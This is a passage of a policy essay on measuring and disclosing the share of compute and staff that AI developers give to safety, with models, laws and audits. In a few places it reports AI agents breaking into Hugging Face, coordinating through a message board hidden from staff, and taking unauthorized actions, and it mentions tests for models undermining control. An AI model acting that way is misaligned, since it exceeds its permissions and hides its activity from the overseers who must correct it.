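The risk rises as people produce and consume more, and falls as they produce more protection. The exponents a and b determine how strongly consumption and protection, respectively, affect the risk. If a and b are equal and consumption doubles, protection has to double to keep the risk constant. If a is twice b, protection has to quadruple.

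Charles Jones of Stanford had published a related model in 2016, in which researchers look either for ideas that raise consumption or for ideas that save lives. In both models, people who already consume a lot gain little from consuming more but have a lot to lose by dying. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, safety's share of resources grows as society gets richer.

Gan reaches a different conclusion about timing because of three assumptions. The limit on lost services weights services equally at every date, however well off customers have become. The danger ends at a known point, so there is less left to prevent as time passes. Safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips, whereas customers benefit from more chips. Gan notes that changing these assumptions can weaken or reverse the result.

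Jones has since studied how much to spend on reducing AI risk in particular. One way to estimate the scale is to put a dollar value on lives, as nuclear regulators do. At $9 million a life, reducing everyone's risk of death by 1 percentage point would be worth $90,000 a person, so even a small chance of extinction can justify very large spending. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes Jones's figures as really big, but quotes him as unable to say exactly what the right number is. The calculation also requires knowing how much risk the money would remove.

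These models, like Gan's, describe what someone acting for society should choose, but a company in a race may choose differently. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who split their spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. The University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy describes a newer model of the same conflict, in which resources used to move faster can't be used to make systems safer. Gan's model has one regulated developer and represents its rivals only by the 12-month limit.

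### Objections and replies

The most basic objection to any numerical target is that nobody knows how effective safety research is. A developer can measure the compute it uses, but no one has measured how much a month of alignment research reduces the chance of catastrophe. If the reduction is very small, a developer that devoted a third of its budget to safety would waste most of it.

Gan shows that whether a developer can keep a safety rule may depend on how productive safety research is. The rule in this example limits the danger to roughly 1 percent a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the rule allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger 5.8 times, which would take about 17 months with all the developer's compute. The developer has at most 30 months, including a permitted delay of up to 12 months, so it cannot keep the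 rule if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

A regulator may be able to choose a sensible share without knowing how productive safety research is. Gan tested 13 versions of the model. In the ten where safety research doesn't advance capabilities, a constant plan chosen in advance came within 0.28 percentage points of the best plan that a fully informed regulator could have chosen from the same set. Choosing without full information therefore made little difference in those versions, but the chosen plan could still leave AI unsafe, since all the plans may do badly if safety research is weak.

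Critics of large targets also doubt that companies have enough good projects or enough people to run them. OpenAI's Superalignment team could hardly have used 20 percent of the company's compute in its first months. In Gan's model, a shortage of useful projects would mean that most safety learning doesn't depend on compute. If nine-tenths of safety learning needed no dedicated compute, raising safety's share from 5 to 15 percent would speed up learning by only 7 percent, compared with 36 percent in the main case.

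But the same shortage strengthens the case for slowing capabilities research, because safety researchers would benefit more from time than from chips. Gan finds that the extra compute for safety should then come from capabilities research, regardless of how much compute customers could use. A target can also rise gradually to allow for the shortage. The AI Futures Project would start at 5 percent and let companies donate compute to outside safety groups, which could help if the companies run short of safety researchers while outside groups still have enough to use the compute.

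Safety research may also make models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 percent of compute its plan gives to safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent directly on them. Since the plan leaves only 5 percent for capabilities research, this would double the effective amount of compute for capabilities.

The group proposes requiring companies to publish the results of research done with the reserved compute, along with most of the code. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors, which would discourage cheating without anyone having to classify every project. The requirement could also make the safety research less useful, because companies might keep their newest methods out of any experiment they had to publish. Alternatively, the group suggests that auditors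 estimate how much each company's safety research would improve its models and adjust the minimum accordingly.

In Gan's model, these side effects matter more than uncertainty about how well safety research works. If safety research also speeds up capabilities, moving compute to it causes less delay, and customers lose less, than the regulator expected. A regulator who knew this in advance could require more safety research. Without that knowledge, the probability of catastrophe under the 11.5 percent limit can be 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary.

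A company that moves compute away from capabilities research can also move it back. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to another AI Futures Project proposal, a deal between the United States and China to pause software progress while building up compute. If the deal broke down, the extra chips would make AI improve much faster than before. The AI Futures Project accepts that this is a serious problem for long international agreements. It is less worried about rules that apply only in the United States, because it doubts they could slow AI for more than about a year before China caught up.

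## Whether a developer's spending share shows its commitment

People who ask for a developer's safety share often want to know whether the company means what it says about safety. The best argument for using the share to judge this is that safety work takes resources the company could use elsewhere. A chip that is running an alignment experiment can't train the next model or serve a paying customer at the same time. A careless company can easily publish the same statement as a careful one, but it is less likely to match the careful company's budget, because it would be giving up chips for something it doesn't value. If Anthropic's safety research cost $144 million to $216 million a quarter in mid-2026, as the rough estimate above suggests, that is a lot to spend on good publicity.

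The share of chips a developer gives to safety is stronger evidence of its commitment when chips are scarce. A company with idle chips gives up almost nothing by lending them to its safety team, but when every team wants more, the division of chips reflects what managers consider most important. OpenAI's refusals of its Superalignment team's requests were therefore better evidence of its priorities than its unkept promise of 20 percent. Similarly, keeping safety's share steady through a quarter when new chips arrive late and customers want more is better evidence of commitment than keeping the same share when chips are plentiful.

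A developer with no commitment to safety would still spend something on it to protect sales, so only part of the spending share can be evidence of commitment. Other objections to using the share as evidence are more serious.

### What the spending buys

A company can spend a lot on safety staff and chips without becoming much safer. OpenAI was already paying for monitoring when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had worked together for months through a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. OpenAI had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, and didn't cover every training run in which models used tools.

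An accident can raise the share of spending that goes to safety. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent $4 million to $15 million on compute to investigate the break-in, and its expanded monitoring uses additional compute. Most definitions would count both as safety spending. The budget alone wouldn't show whether OpenAI had become more careful or had more damage to deal with.

Commitment is arguably a matter of effort, and results are a poor measure of effort. A company might go a year without an accident because it was lucky or because its models were weak. A low safety share is fairly good evidence of weak commitment, since two or three people can't do much safety research at a company that trains frontier models. Even a high share, though, is poor evidence that the company's models are safe.

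### Safety work inside ordinary training

A separate safety budget leaves out safety work that is part of making the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes applying the company's main alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. For example, OpenAI trains models to be more honest about their actions and limits, and improves the reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour. This work uses the same chips that are making the model more capable.

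Suppose the invented company's largest training run takes 40 percent of its research compute, and a tenth of that run teaches the model to be honest and stay within its permissions. That training uses 4 percent of research compute, but none of it counts toward the company's 6 percent safety share. If the company moved the same training to a separate stage run by the safety team, its safety share would rise to 10 percent, though it would use no more compute for safety. The model might also be less safe if it learned these habits only at the end.

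The company could address this by estimating the integrated part and publishing both figures, 6 percent and 10 percent. The estimate would be rough, because one exercise can teach a model both to write code and to admit when the code fails. The integrated part would also be weaker evidence of commitment than the 6 percent, since customers want honest models too. Companies still can't be ranked simply by the share they report, because two that both report 6 percent could be doing very different amounts of safety work if only one builds safety into training.

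### How a target invites relabelling

A spending target gives a company's managers a reason to relabel existing work as safety instead of doing more safety work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people use it as a target. If the invented company had to reach 10 percent, it could do so by reclassifying borderline projects that use 4 percent of its research compute, without changing how it uses any of that compute.

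Staff numbers have the same problem. Starting in April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to what Fortune (2026) calls security work, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that they went to security, reliability and privacy teams. Reliability work usually means keeping a service running, so counting all 150 as safety staff would probably overstate the number. Reassigned teams could also return to their old jobs once they had met certain security criteria, so a count taken before then might include people who soon went back to building products.

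Relabelling can raise a company's reported safety share only so far. A company might stretch 6 percent to 10, but to reach a third it would probably have to call large capabilities projects safety research, and many of its employees would know that this was false. A company that changes its definition can also recalculate its earlier figures. If last year's share also rises from 6 to 10 percent under the new definition, readers can see that the increase came from relabelling. Statements are even easier to change than spending shares, so the risk of relabelling is no reason to rely on statements instead.

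### Who can stop a release

A well-funded safety team may still have little influence. It could report a serious flaw in a model, and the company could release the model anyway. A much smaller team that can delay a release might prevent more harm.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the company's leadership the final decision on what safeguards a model needs before release. A Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

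Staff have more direct power over training. Under the rules OpenAI introduced in August 2026, its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This authority is useful, but it covers emergencies and doesn't let a safety researcher stop the release of a model that behaves badly in less dramatic ways.

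A safety team with a veto also needs money for testing, because otherwise it would have to guess when to use the veto. OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra after internal tests could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, and its framework required it to slow down until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Without those tests, nobody would have known that the rule applied. Still, an outsider who already knows that a company runs serious tests would probably learn more about its commitment from how often its leaders overrule the safety staff than from another percentage point of spending.

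### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI also gave up time for safety in 2026. In August, it disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting for more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety. The interruption was short for Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in early September, according to Fortune.

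Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, when its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage of training. The company delayed it to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety and security work. A count of safety and security staff could include the people who moved, but it would not capture the delay.

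A pause hardly changes a yearly compute share either. Suppose the invented company normally uses 6 of its 100 units of research compute for safety, and for two weeks it stops half of its other research and leaves those chips idle. Safety's share rises to 11 percent during the pause (6 of 53 units). The share for the whole year rises only from 6 to 6.1 percent, although the company gave up nearly half of its research for two weeks.

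How much a developer gives up can also differ greatly from how much everyone else benefits. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The two views are compatible, since Anthropic could lose a good part of its lead while the field as a whole hardly slows down.

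A less dramatic step might slow dangerous capabilities more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models' capabilities. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the full automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts by a group that wants much stricter limits, but they suggest that the length of an announced delay is a poor guide to how much it slows dangerous capabilities.

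Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a delay is real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and needed its chips for the later stages anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose it if it were using a public statement as cover. The staff transfers make the delay more believable, because the transferred staff can't do their old jobs at the same time. Investors didn't seem worried about the cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though other news may have contributed.

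### When a company keeps racing

Some critics think no safety share is large enough while a company races to build more capable systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) that he didn't believe AI could be scaled up safely. He wants the top companies to stop using their computing power to improve models.

Simple arithmetic supports part of this argument. If a company quadruples its research compute in a year, from 100 units to 400, and raises safety's share from 6 to 25 percent, safety research grows from 6 units to 100. But everything else grows from 94 units to 300, so the company can still advance capabilities much faster than before. The company has become safer only if the extra safety research can solve problems faster than the extra capabilities research creates them, and nobody knows whether it can.

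Amodei accepts that spending isn't enough. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that companies must also slow the growth of capabilities so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up. But he considers stopping altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Developers also answer that safety research needs access to frontier models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* points to the new complexity that emerges at each capability level. If a dangerous behaviour appears only in more capable models, researchers can't fully test a remedy until such a model exists. Amodei adds that a leading company can draw its rivals towards better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted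 them, and says this makes those companies more interested in adopting them.

Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He thinks the better practices don't justify the race to superintelligence, because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate.

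Safety researchers' need for frontier models is a good reason to give them access, but a weak reason to build the next model quickly. During a pause, they could still study the newest existing models, and most of those models' weaknesses are far from understood. The developers' answer also makes the safety share more relevant, because a company that trains frontier models partly to study their dangers should give safety research a large part of the compute it uses for research with those models.

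### What to publish alongside the share

A few additional measures would make the share much more informative.

| Additional measure | What readers could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Amounts of compute for safety and for capabilities, in H100-hours | Whether capabilities work is growing faster than safety work |
| Safety shares with and without integrated training, recalculated whenever definitions change | How much safety work the main figure omits, and whether a rise comes from relabelling |
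| The safety teams' requests for chips and staff, with the refusals | What managers choose when resources are scarce |
| Recommendations to delay or restrict a model, who decided, and the outcome | Whether safety staff have real influence |
| Days of delay for safety reasons, compared with a plan dated before the decision | Costs outside the safety budget |
| Part of AI agents' work under monitoring, and the time taken to detect violations | Whether the spending buys working safeguards |

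The dated plan is important because without it, a company could blame any late model on safety. It would also help answer the suspicion that Anthropic's delay was part of a normal training cycle. Companies could keep commercially sensitive dates private until after the release.

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If each document included the safety staff's recommendation and the final decision, readers could count how often managers followed the advice.

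Those counts would need careful interpretation. If a company reports that its leaders never overruled the safety staff, the leaders may have taken every warning seriously, or the staff may have stopped recommending delays they expected the leaders to reject. Confidential interviews with the staff would help show which explanation was right.

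## Laws, reporting rules and audits of safety spending

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a developer to publish the share of its staff, compute or money that goes to safety. The closest thing to such a requirement is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers to give their safety staff adequate resources. A company can do that without telling the public anything. A publication requirement alone wouldn't ensure adequate resources, since a company could comply by truthfully reporting that half a percent goes to safety.

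### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published the code in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models, which are described in the Act as having "systemic risk".

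Under measure 8.2 of the code, a company's management should oversee whether the people responsible for systemic risk have the resources they need, including staff, money, computing power and access to information. These resources must be appropriate to the risks of the company's models. The code sets no percentage, so a company and the Commission's AI Office could easily disagree about whether, for example, 3 percent of research compute is appropriate.

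The code also requires signatories to send the AI Office a report on each model that describes, among other things, the access and resources they gave the teams that evaluated it. This covers testing but leaves out most alignment and interpretability research. If the invented company spent a sixth of its safety compute on testing models before release, the report would cover that sixth. The public might see only a summary without those details.

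The Commission's powers to enforce the rules, which include requesting further information, began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office could reasonably ask for a signatory's safety headcount and compute budget to check whether its resources are appropriate. The answer would normally stay confidential.

### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53 focuses on what companies disclose about their procedures. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists developers' main duties under the law as publishing safety frameworks and transparency reports, reporting critical incidents and protecting whistleblowers. A large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses catastrophic risks, secures its models and governs this work internally, but the framework doesn't have to state how many people do the work or how much compute they get.

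*California SB 53* (2025) comes closest to addressing the resources developers devote to safety in its opening findings, which state that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The findings give legislators' reasons for passing the law but don't oblige companies to do anything.

SB 53 could still punish a false figure, because it forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their own frameworks. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation. If the invented company wrote in its framework that safety research would get 10 percent of research compute, and then falsely reported that it had, California's attorney general could sue. A company that never mentions a percentage avoids this risk. The penalty is also small for these companies. Anthropic's safety research, for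 example, probably used more than $10 million of compute in a single week in July 2026.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it also does not require them to report safety staff, spending or compute. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish an annual report, which could include such figures if the office asked developers for them.

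Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026. Transformer described three major proposals that month, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Depending on their final powers, they might be able to inspect nonpublic staffing and compute records.

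| Rule | Must a developer have adequate safety resources? | Must it report them to an authority? | Must it publish them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, if it signs | Only those for evaluating models, unless the AI Office asks for more | No |
| California's SB 53 | Not explicitly | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not explicitly | No | No |
| US securities law | No | Not as a separate figure | Not as a separate figure |

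### What investors are entitled to know

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. American securities law requires a listed company to disclose its total spending on research and development, and its number of employees if that matters to investors. The law doesn't require a company to divide research spending into safety and capabilities. For financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, a new accounting standard requires listed companies to break down their main expenses further by type of cost, such as pay and depreciation, so the salaries of safety and capabilities researchers will still be reported together.

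Investors can work out little about safety spending from such figures. Gan could derive only a total from Anthropic's registration statement that combined safety with everything else except serving paying customers. Published totals are even less useful for developers inside larger companies. For example, the research spending reported by Google's parent company, Alphabet, covers much more than Google DeepMind.

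A company must disclose a fact if leaving it out would make its other statements misleading. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue over such half-truths under the main anti-fraud rule, but not over pure silence. The rules for registration statements are somewhat stricter, because a company is also liable for leaving out anything the regulations require. In both cases the omitted fact must be material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

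Suppose the invented company told investors that it devotes 10 percent of its research resources to safety. Ten percent of its researchers do work on safety, but its safety teams get only 6 percent of research compute, so investors could argue that the statement was a half-truth. If the company had said that it "invests heavily in safety", a court would probably find that too vague to mislead anyone. So although securities law discourages companies from publishing false figures, it also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to remove accurate figures.

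### An accounting system for chips

Dean and Larsen propose a disclosure that would provide the missing figure for compute. They designed it to verify a slowdown in capabilities research, and it counts safety research mainly as part of the remaining compute.

The company first logs every computing job, including its chip-hours, the type of chip and when it ran. For a research job, the log also records the owner, code and data. Because AI agents now start many jobs, the log links each job to the agent that started it and to any jobs or agents it launched. An auditor could follow these links from an innocent-looking job to a large training run. For customer use, the log records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the conversation is later used for training. It also includes the conversation itself unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep it.

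The company then converts all the chip-hours to one unit, such as H100-hours. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle.

The next table applies Dean and Larsen's illustrative percentages to a company with the equivalent of one million H100s (an invented number) over two weeks, the reporting period they suggest. One million chips provide 336 million chip-hours in that time.

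| Use | Share of all compute | H100-hours in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 215.0 million |
| Other research | 4% | 13.4 million |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 13.4 million |
| Serving customers | 19% | 63.8 million |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 6.7 million |
| Idle | 7% | 23.5 million |

If the customer use that feeds into training counts towards capabilities, they get 66 percent of all compute, 16.5 times as much as other research. The "other research" category doesn't exactly match safety research, because it could include work such as a study of how AI affects jobs, while alignment work that also improves the product is counted under capabilities. If a quarter of the other research were unrelated to safety, safety research would have 3 percent of all compute, or 4.4 percent of research compute. To report a safety share, the company would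 need to add one more category to its accounts.

The published disclosure would also contain the conversion rates between chips, an estimate of the error, and a list of discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen want it to describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company classed as something other than capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Such a sample would probably expose widespread relabelling. If a tenth of the compute in this category actually went to capabilities work, there would be a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) that at least one of the 30 projects would show it. If only 2 percent did, the chance would be 45 percent. Both figures assume that the descriptions are honest and detailed enough for a reader to recognise capabilities work.

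Finally, an outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the framework that SB 53 requires, and later move it to financial filings or a new regulation with heavier penalties.

### How a company could misreport

The simplest ways to cheat are to leave a job out of the log or to log it with false details. An auditor could detect a large omission by comparing the logged total with chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use. False details are harder to find because the total would still be right.

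A company could also use compute outside its own accounts, for example by paying a contractor to generate training data on the contractor's chips, or it could classify capabilities work as something else. Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about these two methods because neither requires an outright lie. They recommend that companies state in each disclosure that they are not using either one.

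A company could also inflate its safety share through the rates it uses to convert other chips into H100s. Suppose it ran all its safety research on Amazon's Trainium2 chips and counted each as a full H100, while Epoch AI's method counts each as about two-thirds of one. If everything else ran on H100s, a reported safety share of 4 percent would be about 2.7 percent by that method. Readers could correct for this if the company published its conversion rates and which chips each category used.

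Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create. They estimate that more robust auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under that pressure.

The scheme's usefulness for measuring a safety share depends on whether the 6 percent error is a fraction of each category or of all compute. In the first case, a reported 4 percent for other research would mean between 3.8 and 4.2 percent, which is excellent. In the second, the true figure could be anything from zero to 10 percent. It seems wiser to assume the second, since the scheme is meant to catch hidden capabilities work. An error of that size is tolerable when capabilities research takes 64 percent of compute. It would matter more if capabilities research were capped at 19 percent, because a company that hid another 6 percent would be doing almost a third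 more of it than it reported. Measuring a safety share of a few percent would need a more precise audit.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's 2026 study of Anthropic is the best evidence of what outsiders can learn from inside a developer. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on headcount, training compute and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic gave it data on its training compute "in each domain".

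METR was studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and it didn't publish the share of resources Anthropic devotes to safety. But much of the data it examined is the kind an auditor would need to calculate that share. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

Readers saw much less of the evidence than METR did. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

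METR didn't settle its own question either, even with inside access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. The share of resources that a developer devotes to safety should be easier to establish, because that mostly requires adding up records, though an auditor would still have to decide which records are about safety.

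METR also caught things that outsiders would have missed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private report put the central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with that number but left a different impression. A company could do the same when reporting its safety share, by describing 5.1 percent as "more than 5 percent" and 4.9 percent as "about 5 percent".

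In an earlier review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had mistakenly counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but considered the report's evidence inadequate to show it. An auditor checking the share of resources a company devotes to safety could similarly accept that 6 percent is roughly right but reject the method that produced it.

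Anthropic says it plans to let outsiders check its compute figures. Along with its estimate of safety's share in September, it announced that it would embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Their tasks would include monitoring the company's published metrics, one of which is its compute allocation.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

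On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site workspace, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

The assessments cover models and safeguards. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. None of the four has announced a plan to measure OpenAI's safety staff or compute.

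The terms would make such a measurement difficult to publish anyway. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If a researcher told Apollo that managers had refused the alignment team's requests for chips, as happened to the Superalignment team, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a record of the refusals before it could report this. If OpenAI declined to confirm something, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

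Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar limits on a six-week assessment that starts in December. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but will say which requests OpenAI refused. The complete findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone independent of OpenAI's managers will read even the parts that the public can't.

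Transluce says this isn't the "employee-level" access that OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the access, since no one forced OpenAI to give it to these groups.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it makes less sense for a safety share, because a company can't change how it used its chips last quarter. It would only give the company time to improve the next quarter's figure and publish the two together.

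### Cost, secrecy and gaming

The outside labour for an audit looks cheap. METR's study took about 27 person-weeks, or half a year of one person's work. Auditing every two-week disclosure that thoroughly would take almost 14 full-time people per company, so a regulator would probably prefer occasional deep audits with lighter checks in between. Logging would cost the company more than the outside labour, although the company needs much of the same information to run its data centres. Nobody seems to have published a cost estimate for the stricter auditing that Dean and Larsen want.

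The need to keep some information secret is a more serious objection. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster. If that is true, publishing those details could do harm as well as cost Anthropic money.

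The share of its resources that a developer devotes to safety reveals very little about how to build a model. Anthropic published its own figure of 6 percent voluntarily. Frequently published figures for capabilities research are more sensitive, because rivals could infer from a sudden jump that a large training run had begun. A company could give these figures to the auditor immediately and publish them some months later. Congress could also get information that the public can't. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, partly to obtain METR's full report.

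Audits can also create pressure to game the figures. An assessor who depends on a company for access next year has a reason to avoid a quarrel, even if the company doesn't pay them. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), but it does use access and free computing that AI companies provide. A law that guaranteed auditors' access would weaken this pressure, especially if a regulator chose the auditor.

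Dean and Larsen concede that executives could still lie, or that staff could hide work from them. They expect legal liability to help because a chief executive who might have to answer for a false figure would want employees to check it first. By contrast, OpenAI never publicly reported any figures for its 20 percent promise.
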